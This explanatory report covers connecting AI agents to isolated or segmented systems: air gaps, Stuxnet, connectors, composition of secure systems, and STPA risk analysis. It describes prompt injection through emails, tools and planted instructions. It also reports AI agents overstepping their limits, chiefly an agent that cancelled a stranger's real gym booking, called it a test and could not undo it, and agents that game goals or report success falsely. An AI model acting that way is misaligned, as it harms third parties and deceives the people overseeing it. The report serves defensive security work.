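# Connecting AI to isolated systems and preventing unauthorised data access

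## Isolated systems, AI agents and the kinds of connection between them

Many organisations protect their most sensitive computer systems partly by keeping them separate from other systems. A power station runs its controls on a network that office computers cannot reach, and a hospital keeps payroll and patient records in separate databases. Connecting AI to such a system means giving an AI model the ability to read from it or act on it. Preventing unauthorised data access means ensuring that the model and its users see only the data they are authorised to see. Both tasks are part of cyber security, and most of the available methods come from that field. The new element is software that chooses its next step as it runs, so nobody has specified in advance which records it will open or which commands it will send.

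### What isolation is and what it protects

The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a system has no link to other networks. Specialists still argue over how to word the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, reproduces two candidates from a mailing-list discussion, both of which allow a person to carry data across on a memory stick. Under the first, there is no connection of any kind, including wireless, and a person must move any data across with a transfer device. The second extends an older standard definition, under which data crosses only by hand, to rule out wireless links.

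Segmentation is a looser form of isolation that divides a network into zones and limits the traffic between them, usually with firewalls, which pass or block traffic according to rules. The safest rule is an allowlist, which permits listed destinations or actions and refuses everything else. Industrial plants commonly arrange their zones in layers, with machinery at the bottom and office systems at the top. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring layers. It also describes one-way gateways, which let data leave a protected network but let nothing enter by the same path.

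Other forms of isolation work within a single building or even one machine. Separate databases prevent one login from giving access to all the data. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Its strength depends largely on outbound access, the set of network destinations that a program inside can reach.

All of these keep intruders out, but isolation has also made up for missing security checks inside the system. The clearest case is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes in places such as power stations and water works. Stouffer and colleagues note that early OT systems were isolated and ran their own specialised protocols. Such equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and much of it is still designed as if it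 were isolated. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," they write, meaning that a device does not check who is sending it a command. Anyone who can reach the network may be able to forge a sensor reading or replay an old instruction. Some devices may lack the memory for these checks to be added later, and where they can be added, the work is slow because operators have to plan any outage days or weeks ahead.

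A similar problem arises in office software, where an internal web page with no password is tolerable while only six people in one department can open it, but not once something else on that network can read it too. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk in critical infrastructure, lists the assumptions on which operators historically secured these environments, including segmented networks, stable procedures and decisions made at human speed. An AI connection can undermine all three at once.

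Many of these systems, though, already had outside connections before AI arrived. Business reporting, remote maintenance and cloud services have been opening paths into OT for years, and Stouffer and colleagues already considered air gaps insufficient protection in 2023. An AI connection will often be added to several older ones that nobody has fully mapped.

### Stuxnet and the limits of an air gap

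Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack across an air gap. Its makers aimed it at industrial equipment, probably in Iran, run by small computers called programmable logic controllers. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, many of which have no network connection.

Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* reconstructs the worm's likely route, but describes this as speculation based on the worm's technical features. In this account, someone with access to the site, perhaps a contractor, brought the worm in, possibly on a removable drive. It spread over the local network and onto other removable drives, which finally carried it to a programming computer that was never connected to an untrusted network. From there it altered the code on the controllers and hid the changes from the operators. How the infected drive got inside remains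 unclear. An analyst in iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* could only guess that somebody had persuaded a plant worker to use it.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. The key computer probably had no outbound access, so the attackers could not control the worm remotely and had to build every function needed for the sabotage into it. Symantec's analysts estimate that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, and that it required the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing. The worm also spread beyond its target, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Symantec could detect only machines able to contact the attackers' servers, so the count excludes any behind a working air gap.

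Stuxnet's makers had the budget to get past the air gap, which kept out everyone without that sort of money. A permanent AI connection makes such an attack less expensive, because an attacker who gains control of the agent at one end also gains the live channel that Stuxnet's makers had to do without.

### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text. It cannot open files or send messages by itself. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe the parts of an agent that surround the model.

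Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a script. Data sources supply material the model did not learn in training, often by retrieval, which means fetching documents from a store and placing them in the model's input. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or sessions, so something the agent read for one purpose may turn up in work for another. An agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a system. The agencies warn that attackers can steal credentials when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or store them badly.

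An attacker could get in through any part of an agent system. The system as a whole is also a target because it holds users' requests, company documents and the keys to other systems in one place. Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task, which makes it harder to know how many programs are using a given key.

### What a connector does

A connector is any link through which an AI system reads from or acts on another system, such as a programming interface, a plug-in or a login session. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and data source. The Model Context Protocol gives them a common standard. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to the Agentic AI Wiki's *MCP*.

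Model Context Protocol (2025) defines three roles. The host is the application the user works in, clients are connectors inside the host, and servers are services that supply data and functions. A server can offer resources (material to read), prompts (message templates) and tools. Each client communicates with exactly one server, which may run on the user's machine or elsewhere.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which invoices are overdue. The host puts the question into the model's input together with a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as an invoice search, and the values to pass to it, such as a date. The client sends this request to the server, which searches the accounting database using whatever credential its owner gave it. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to write an answer.

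Two features of this sequence cause many of the problems. First, the database receives the server's credential, so it has no record of which employee made the request unless the connector also passes on the employee's identity. Second, the result enters the model's input as text, alongside the user's question. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that a tool can therefore send arbitrary instructions back to the model.

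A standard does not remove either difficulty. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes the host responsible for enforcing security boundaries and has clients and servers declare on each request which features they support. Authorisation is separate from feature support, so somebody still has to decide what an identified person or program may read or do on every server the host can reach.

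### Six connections, ranked by power

A water company that wants an AI agent to help plan pump maintenance could connect the agent in any of six ways, listed here from least to most powerful.

| Connection | What the agent can do | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exported file | Read a copy of last month's pump readings | The employee who chose the file |
| Live read access | See a fixed set of readings as they arrive | The designer who chose the set |
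| Query access | Compose its own searches of the maintenance database | Everything the database account can read |
| Write access | Change a record, a schedule or a pump setting | The commands that the connector accepts |
| Standing login | Use an account that stays signed in, at any hour | Everything the account can do, in every system it opens |
| Link between agents | Have a purchasing agent order parts | The permissions of every agent along the chain |

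With an exported file, a person looks at the data each time before the agent gets it. Live access removes that check. Query access removes another, because the agent can combine tables in ways the designer never considered. Two lists that are harmless separately may reveal something confidential when combined.

The difference between read and write access matters most where machinery is involved. Stouffer and colleagues recount that in 2013 an Iranian computer security company obtained remote access to a computer controlling the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York. The company could view the water level, the temperature and the state of the sluice gate. It could not move the gate, but only because the gate's control happened to be disconnected for maintenance, not because the connection was designed to be read-only. In the same handbook, they warn that many systems that plants use to monitor sensors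 can also reconfigure them, so a "read-only" label may not be reliable.

Links between agents come last because permissions add up along them. The six agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only on the day it is installed. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments, which the logs record as a trusted agent's normal activity. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires.

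The ranking is rough. Query access to patient records can do far more harm than write access to a canteen menu, so anyone judging a connection has to consider the data and machinery it reaches as well as its type.

### Connections that arrive unannounced

An organisation may acquire a connection without deciding to, when a vendor switches on an AI feature in a product the organisation already uses. The product already held the data, so no new cable, account or firewall rule appears, but a model now reads that data, perhaps on the vendor's computers. This usually gives the model live read or query access, although some features can also send messages or edit records.

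In the other case, an employee installs an AI tool in a web browser and lets it work in a session where they have already logged in. Until that session ends, the system at the other end treats the tool's requests as the employee's own. A firewall between the office and the internal system will not help much, because it allows connections from the employee's computer.

Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for unapproved or undocumented use of AI systems in an organisation's work, without security review or logging. They write that in infrastructure companies it may include asking a public chatbot for help with troubleshooting or incident analysis. An inventory that lists only approved projects will miss such use.

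### Four kinds of unauthorised data access

Unauthorised data access means reading data without the authority to have it, or passing data to someone who lacks that authority. Both count even if nobody broke a technical barrier. This matters especially for AI systems, because the software often has working permission to open the data.

*The agent exceeds its authority.* The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can open every meeting in the company, although its task concerns only the meetings of the person asking. Reading anyone else's meetings goes beyond what the task justifies, but it triggers no alarm because the settings allow it. The agent may have been misconfigured, or it may have inherited a role from another account.

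*The agent shows permitted data to a person who lacks permission.* An AI personnel assistant may need salary records to prepare the payroll. If an employee asks it what the finance director earns and it answers, it reveals data that the employee is not entitled to see. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate powers gets it to use them on their behalf. This can happen even when the person asking means no harm.

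*An outsider steers the agent.* Someone without an account writes an email or web page containing text that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This technique is called prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails that target an agent monitoring a mailbox and lead it to download malicious software.

*Staff give data to an unapproved tool.* An engineer pastes a fault log into a public chatbot to get a quick diagnosis. The engineer was allowed to read the log and nobody broke into a system, but the company that runs the chatbot now holds data that the plant's owner never agreed to give it. Tighter permissions on the organisation's own agents would not prevent this.

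A real incident may combine several of these. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An outsider directed the attack, but the amount of customer data within reach depended on the stored permissions and the lack of barriers between the agents.

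## Why the effects of a new connection are hard to predict

In the customer-support example above, one manager might have approved the agent and another the scheduling component, and each could have defended the decision, but the two together caused the damage. This often happens with connections. Some of the reasons are simple arithmetic and apply to any link between computers, while others arise because an AI agent chooses its own next step.

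### New paths between old systems

Suppose a water company has 40 devices on its plant network and 400 machines on its office network, with a firewall that blocks all traffic between them. The company gives one agent a login session in each network so that it can compare pump readings with maintenance records. Information can now travel through the agent between any device and any machine, in either direction, so 40 × 400 = 16,000 pairs that had no path between them now have one.

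The number of pairs grows by multiplication. One more plant device adds 400 pairs. Giving the agent access to 50 cloud services would add another 22,000, because each service pairs with all 440 existing machines and devices. An inspector who spent one minute on each of the original 16,000 pairs would need about 33 eight-hour working days.

Nobody would check all 16,000 pairs one by one. If the devices come in five models and the office machines in four standard set-ups, there are only 20 kinds of pair to consider, and most of those are harmless. The figure of 16,000 also assumes that the agent can reach everything on both sides. If its plant session covers three devices, the total falls to 1,200, which is a good argument for least privilege. Somebody has to be able to rule out every possibility in the total, but the total doesn't show how many are dangerous.

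However, grouping machines can hide important differences between them. One of the 400 office machines may be the computer that a contractor uses for remote maintenance. It looks like the others in the inventory, but it connects to a network outside the company.

An AI agent with access to both office and plant networks creates paths between them that a network map will not show. The agent reads a work order in its office session, the model turns that text into an action, and the agent sends a command in its plant session. The firewall registers only two permitted sessions. Whether a sentence in a work order can change a pump setting depends on how the model responds to it, which no firewall rule covers.

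### Connectors in combination

An agent with 12 connectors has 66 possible pairs of connectors (12 × 11 / 2). In one pair, the first connector might read a mailbox and the second publish to the company's website. Each is reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to publish the text of a private email.

Suppose a system has 12 connectors, which form 66 pairs, and each pair independently has a 1% chance of a harmful interaction. The chance that all 66 pairs are harmless is 0.99⁶⁶, or about 51.5%, which leaves a 48.5% chance of at least one harmful pair. A reviewer who approves each connector individually would not examine any of these pairs.

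| Connectors | Pairs | Chance of a harmful pair, at 1% each | Chance of a harmful pair, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 66 | 48.5% | 6.4% |
| 24 | 276 | 93.8% | 24.1% |

The 1% is an invented figure, and the last column depends heavily on it. Whatever the true figure is, doubling the number of connectors roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The calculation assumes that pairs fail independently, but whatever makes one pair harmful will probably affect others, because all 12 connectors feed the same model and several may use the same credential. If all 66 pairs fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but a failure would affect every pair. If no two pairs can fail together, the chance of a failure is 66%. The average number of harmful pairs is 0.66 however the failures are related, but simultaneous failures are harder to survive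 because the backup may fail along with the system it was meant to replace.

Thapa and colleagues describe the same problem between organisations. Otherwise unconnected infrastructure companies may rely on the same model, software library or update channel, so a compromise there exposes all of them at once.

Counting pairs also misses harm that needs three connectors. For example, one connector reads a confidential table, another writes summaries into a shared folder, and a third copies that folder to a supplier. Twelve connectors make 220 possible groups of three. The calculation also gives the chance that a harmful combination exists, not the chance that anything sets it off. A fixed program may never use the combination in ten years, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task is much more likely to come across it.

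### Two secure systems can make an insecure one

In the 1980s, computer scientists working on systems for classified information found that testing two systems before joining them can fail as a precaution, even when both tests are perfect.

Non-interference requires, roughly, that nothing users do with secret material affects what users without clearance can see. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) sets out the exact versions of this property. A trace is the record of all inputs and outputs in one run, and a system is the set of all traces it can produce. Generalised non-interference requires that for any trace, and any change to the secret inputs, the system could also have produced a trace that contains the changed inputs and looks the same to an uncleared observer. The observer therefore cannot work out what the secret inputs were.

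McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have such a property can produce a combined system that lacks it. The usual demonstration, simplified below, uses machines that count messages.

During the morning, cleared staff may send machine A one secret message. At noon, A publishes one word, "odd" or "even", for the number of secret messages it has handled. To protect the staff, A first tosses a coin, and on heads it sends one dummy message over its secret line, which is included in the count. A member of the public who reads "odd" cannot tell whether the staff sent a message or A sent a dummy. Machine B follows the same rules for whatever reaches it over its own secret line, so its word reveals nothing secret either.

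Engineers now join the two secret lines, so that A's dummies go to B and B's go to A. Every dummy passes through both machines and adds one to both counts, but a real message from the staff adds one only to A's. The published words therefore differ if the staff sent a message and match if they did not. Anyone who compares them learns the secret with certainty, although neither machine has changed and either word alone still reveals nothing about it.

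The leak depends on the loop between A and B. If the line ran only from A to B, and B sent its own dummies elsewhere, A would not count B's dummies and an observer would learn nothing from the comparison. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference is preserved in general when systems are joined without feedback. They also gave a method of joining systems with feedback that preserves it. McLean found that several related properties survive when one system only feeds another, but that only the stricter ones reliably survive when there is feedback.

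An agent with read and write access to a database forms a loop, because it acts on the data and then reads the result. A one-way export creates no such loop, which is a theoretical reason to prefer one-way transfer, in addition to the practical ones. The theorems cannot be used to certify an AI connection, because nobody can list all the traces a language model might produce. They do show that a joined system is not necessarily safe just because each part passed its test.

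McLean adds that these properties belong to the whole set of traces, so the log of one run cannot show whether a system has them. Removing behaviour can also destroy such a property. For example, if a programmer deleted the dummy messages to save bandwidth, A's published word would reveal whether the staff had written.

Some security properties survive any connection. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. If systems that each have this property are linked, the combined system has it too. Everyday tools tend to enforce weaker properties. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) examines the condition enforced by practical checkers such as Jif and SPARK Examiner, which ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program keeps running. Two programs that each meet this condition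 can leak information when they run side by side and exchange data.

Permissions can go wrong in a similar loop. Suppose an office system lets its clerks use the plant system as "viewers", while a separate rule lets plant viewers use the office system as "managers". Each rule looked fine to the administrator who wrote it, but a clerk who follows both returns to the office system with a manager's access. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian proved that most problems of finding the best secure way to join systems are NP-complete, even when the access rules are very simple, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But they also showed that an organisation can build a secure whole step by step from secure local joins, which reduces the work.

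### Perrow on complexity and tight coupling

Accidents can happen without an attacker or a secret. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified industries by how complex and how tightly coupled their systems are. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly on the last, with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled, and dams tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled. He argued that such systems will eventually have an accident in which several small faults combine, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, though they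 may be rare.

His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and workers had left valves on the backup supply closed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

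An AI connection can increase both features. If a maintenance planner receives an exported file every Monday, a wrong figure can sit in the file for days before anyone notices it. With a live link and write access, an agent can act on the same figure within seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example of how faults might then accumulate. A small coordination flaw causes several agents to pass a vague task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Parts of the system fail, an agent produces a made-up result, and the others treat it as true. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and allows access to confidential documents.

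Thapa and colleagues construct a similar scenario in which a person acts on the AI's advice. An attacker tampers with documents that an electricity operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching step that looks like normal procedure, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the wrong information, which delays the recovery. Both scenarios illustrate the idea but don't show how often such things happen.

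Perrow's theory has had serious critics. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup arrangements and a habit of letting the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) challenged their view with a history of near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons, some in organisations with excellent safety reputations.

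Another objection, from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, is that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to classify a system as dangerous after it has failed. Hopkins also doubted that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and engineers at the manufacturer had written warnings that never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. On this account, poor management caused the accident and could have been corrected.

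Because of these objections, Perrow's theory is of little use for calculating risk. It still suggests two things to check about a proposed connection: whether staff can see how its parts affect one another, and whether they would have time to step in. Safety engineers have since developed system-theoretic analysis, which they use to find missing or ineffective controls across the whole system.

### What the agent adds

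A fixed program with the same two logins would also create 16,000 paths between the plant and the office, but it would use only the paths written in its code, which a reviewer could read. An agent chooses its path as it runs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts because the model's output is partly random, its input may include different earlier material, or something in its surroundings has changed. A successful test therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way next time. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 200, a team that tests it 50 times has a 78% chance of missing the problem.

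The agencies also warn that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences, which can turn a minor error into a major one. An agent with 12 tools can carry out a five-step task in 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences if it may use a tool more than once. The agencies report that agents more often select tools with persuasive descriptions, so a supplier could change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a tool's description without changing the tool itself.

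Chaining can also make a model more capable than tests of its separate skills suggest. In a notice of 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual hacking tasks, but it was the first to link them into a complete intrusion without help. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

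Another reason is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal in a way its user or designer did not want. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats on the way. It did not finish the race, but it scored more than human players usually did.

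The agencies give an office equivalent, in which an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The server would then be available more of the time but easier to break into. The agent might have needed access to the update settings for other parts of its job, so anyone reviewing its permissions could easily have approved that access.

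### The gym-booking case

Specification gaming came to public attention in Australia through a case about booking a fitness class. ABC News reported the case in August 2026, although it had happened in April, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* (a repost of a BBC report). A man in Melbourne, whom most reports call Andrew, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to Anthropic's model Claude. Booking classes had become a chore, so he asked the agent to do it.

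An AI agent booked places at a gym months further ahead than the gym allowed. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the gym's website displayed booking limits that the underlying system did not enforce. Members who used the website would not have noticed, but the agent used the programming interface, where the limits did not apply.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it had tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, the cancellation had gone through, and Andrew was now third. The agent described this as a test, but it had used a real person's booking. When Andrew asked it to restore the stranger's place, it said it could not. He then had the agent report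 the flaw to the software supplier.

His request was ambiguous. He had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming. It noted that the agent had completed the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved and then could not reverse.

There is less evidence than the headlines suggest, and almost all of it comes from Andrew and his agent's messages. Information Age reports that many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. He has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to speak to the BBC. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic would not comment and that the software company does not discuss specific security matters. According to IBTimes UK, no Australian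 regulator or police force had publicly called the incident an attack. The Directorate's notice relies on the ABC report. The sequence of events is plausible, but nobody has published an independent examination of it.

### Is this ordinary misconfiguration?

Some security specialists think incidents like this one are old mistakes that have been given a new name. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* identifies the gym's flaw as broken object level authorisation, a familiar type of flaw in which a system fails to check whether a user has permission to change someone else's data. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had not created the weakness and had only found it faster than a person would.

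Daniel Card, a security consultant, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that AI agents are computer programs, and that firewalls, patches and monitoring can observe or block anything a program does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to handle AI risk within their existing security frameworks.

History supports this view. A remote-maintenance login into both networks would have created the same 16,000 paths, and Perrow and McCullough were writing decades before anyone had such an agent. The view also leads to a remedy. If the gym's system had checked who was cancelling whose booking, the agent could not have removed the stranger.

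People who see something new in these cases accept all of that but point to what happened before the cancellation. The flaw already existed, but there is no report of anyone using it before then, and a person or program had to try it before anything could be cancelled. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent given a goal, tools and access sometimes takes an action nobody intended, and may then report that the task went well. It does not reliably recognise limits that an employee would take for granted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the same pattern in dozens of breaches, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. People set the objective, and the agents improvised a way to reach it. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Stuart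 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also attributes the problem to actions that the original instructions did not spell out.

Whether the sceptics are right depends on what counts as a misconfiguration. If the word covers every permission that later contributes to harm, their explanation is true by definition but does not help anyone identify the risk beforehand. A stricter definition would include only settings that a competent reviewer could have identified as faulty before the event. The gym's missing check easily meets that definition, but the server agent's access to update settings may not if the agent needed it for legitimate work.

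One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether the harm would still happen if a fixed script with the same credentials replaced the agent. If so, the agent's choices did not cause the harm.

| Effect | What misconfiguration explains | What the agent's choices explain |
|---|---|---|
| New paths between plant and office | Why the paths exist | Which path the agent takes |
| A leak from two joined systems | Little, since both may have correct settings | Nothing, since fixed programs leak too |
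| The stranger's cancelled booking | Why the cancellation worked | Why anyone attempted it |
| Security updates switched off to keep a server running | The agent's access, if its work did not require it | Why it used the access against its owner's interests |
| Different actions on identical prompts | Nothing | The randomness of the model and changes in its input |

In the gym case, a script that only booked classes would not have affected the stranger, and neither would the same agent connected to a properly protected system. The sceptics are right that the repair was an ordinary authorisation check, but they are less convincing about prediction. Leaving a function unprotected was never good practice, but before agents it often caused no trouble if users had no reason to look for it. That is less reliable now that any customer's assistant may explore the programming interface while carrying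 out a task.

Better models might reduce the problem. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the newest models from leading laboratories usually refuse to behave this way. But according to the BBC report that SigmaLive reposted, the model involved was Claude Opus 4.6, which came from one of those laboratories. Even a model that usually refuses will sometimes go ahead, so whoever approves a connection has to consider everything the agent's credentials allow, including actions unrelated to its task.

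## Deciding whether to connect, and mapping what the connection reaches

It is easiest to limit what an agent can do before anyone gives it credentials. The decision takes six steps: stating the task, looking for a simpler tool, listing existing connections, tracing what the new one would reach, naming the unacceptable losses, and deciding who owns the risk. An early step can settle the decision. For example, there is no need to analyse an agent if a spreadsheet formula would do the job.

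The procurement agent described earlier, which has access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts, shows how the steps work.

### From the task to the owner of the risk

A reviewer can judge what access the software needs only if its task is specific. From "Match each invoice to its purchase order and list the mismatches for a clerk", a reviewer can see that the software must read two kinds of record and write to one list. "Help with procurement" is too vague to review, because almost any access would help. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, favour agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for an agent with a wide scope. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise adding explicit "do-not-do" rules to the objective.

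Once someone has stated the task this precisely, a simpler tool may be enough. A database query can match invoices to orders using the same rules every time. An agent is more useful when the next step depends on something nobody can specify in advance, such as a supplier's explanation of a missing delivery. Even then, a model could read an exported file and draft a reply for a clerk to send. The agencies also suggest asking whether the organisation could drop a low-value process.

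The next step is to list existing connections. Network diagrams and supplier contracts show the declared ones, but undeclared ones are harder to find. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with managers at Australian infrastructure operators, who said that vendors had switched on AI features in approved products, sometimes mentioning it only in the small print. Some administrators had installed tools without approval. At one organisation, staff had built their own retrieval systems, which management discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. A reviewer therefore needs to check release notes, browser extensions and logs of outgoing traffic, and to ask staff what they use. People will answer more honestly if the organisation promises not to punish them.

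The reviewer can then trace what the new connection reaches, first by listing everything each credential gives access to, including what the task doesn't need, and then by identifying who can add material to each system and who acts on its output.

| System | What the agent reaches directly | What it reaches at second hand | Who can put material in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Invoices, suppliers' bank details, payment approvals | The bank, which pays whatever the company approves | Suppliers, through their invoices |
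| Email | Every mailbox the agent can open | Any account that sends password-reset links to those mailboxes | Anyone with an email address |
| Contracts | Prices, terms, confidential schedules | Staff and other agents that rely on the stored version | Staff, and suppliers who return edited drafts |

The worst paths often cross from one row to another. For example, an outsider who can write only to the mailbox may be able to influence a payment. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. The map should also cover what the agent could work out from the data. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues about AI analysis that could reveal a coworker's pay without breaking any access rule.

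Once the map is complete, the people affected can list the losses they would not accept. They should do this before discussing safeguards, because people who trust a safeguard can easily leave out a loss they think it prevents. Suppliers are also affected, since the procurement agent can read their confidential prices, but they probably won't attend the meeting.

Finally, somebody has to own the risk, and the agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. The procurement agent crosses the boundary between finance and legal, so neither department's head can accept the risk to both the payments and the contracts. The owner should be someone senior enough to answer for both, with the power to switch the agent off.

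### Five categories of risk

In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five categories, which a reviewer can use to check the map for gaps.

*Privilege* risks come from the access an agent holds. The agent may have more access than its task requires, or someone may steal its keys and act under its name. Monitoring software may not detect the theft, because the intruder looks like a familiar program doing permitted work.

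*Design and configuration* risks come from decisions made while setting up the system, such as storing the permissions that let an attacker misuse the customer-support agent.

*Behaviour* risks arise when an agent uses its access in a way its owner did not want. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. It does both, although the employee is not in the privileged IT group.

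*Structural* risks lie in the links between agents, tools and suppliers. For example, someone might publish a malicious tool under almost the same name as a legitimate one and wait for an agent to select it.

*Accountability* risks make it hard to work out what happened. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the records and a third approves it, their separate logs may not show which agent caused a mistake.

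The categories overlap. The agencies class the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but the agent could delete them only because it had excessive privileges, and the deletion creates an accountability problem. A reviewer who puts each danger in only one category may fix only one of its causes. The categories also don't show how likely each danger is or how to find the specific dangers in a given system, so the agencies recommend a method from safety engineering.

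### How system-theoretic process analysis works

Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on aircraft and self-driving vehicles to find ways a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with anti-theft devices, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, its movement set off the devices. The devices and the ferry had all worked as designed, but the cars could not drive off until tow trucks arrived.

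The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses these actions using a process model, which is its current picture of the process. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. The software's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

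An analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is damage to something of value that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
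3. They look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, because the controller does give it, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. In the fourth step, analysts also ask how an adversary could cause each fault, so that the analysis covers security as well as accidents.

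### The procurement agent, worked through

The agencies recommend STPA but don't apply it to their own examples. The following analysis of the procurement agent assumes an ordinary company that orders goods, receives them and then pays.

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses money | The payment queue contains a payment the company does not owe, or one to an unverified account | The queue must contain only payments the company owes, to verified accounts |
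| The company is bound by bad terms | A contract contains terms that no authorised person has approved | An authorised person must approve every term |
| Confidential prices leak | A supplier holds another supplier's prices | Each supplier must hold only its own prices |
| Deliveries stop | An undisputed invoice is overdue | The company must pay undisputed invoices on time |

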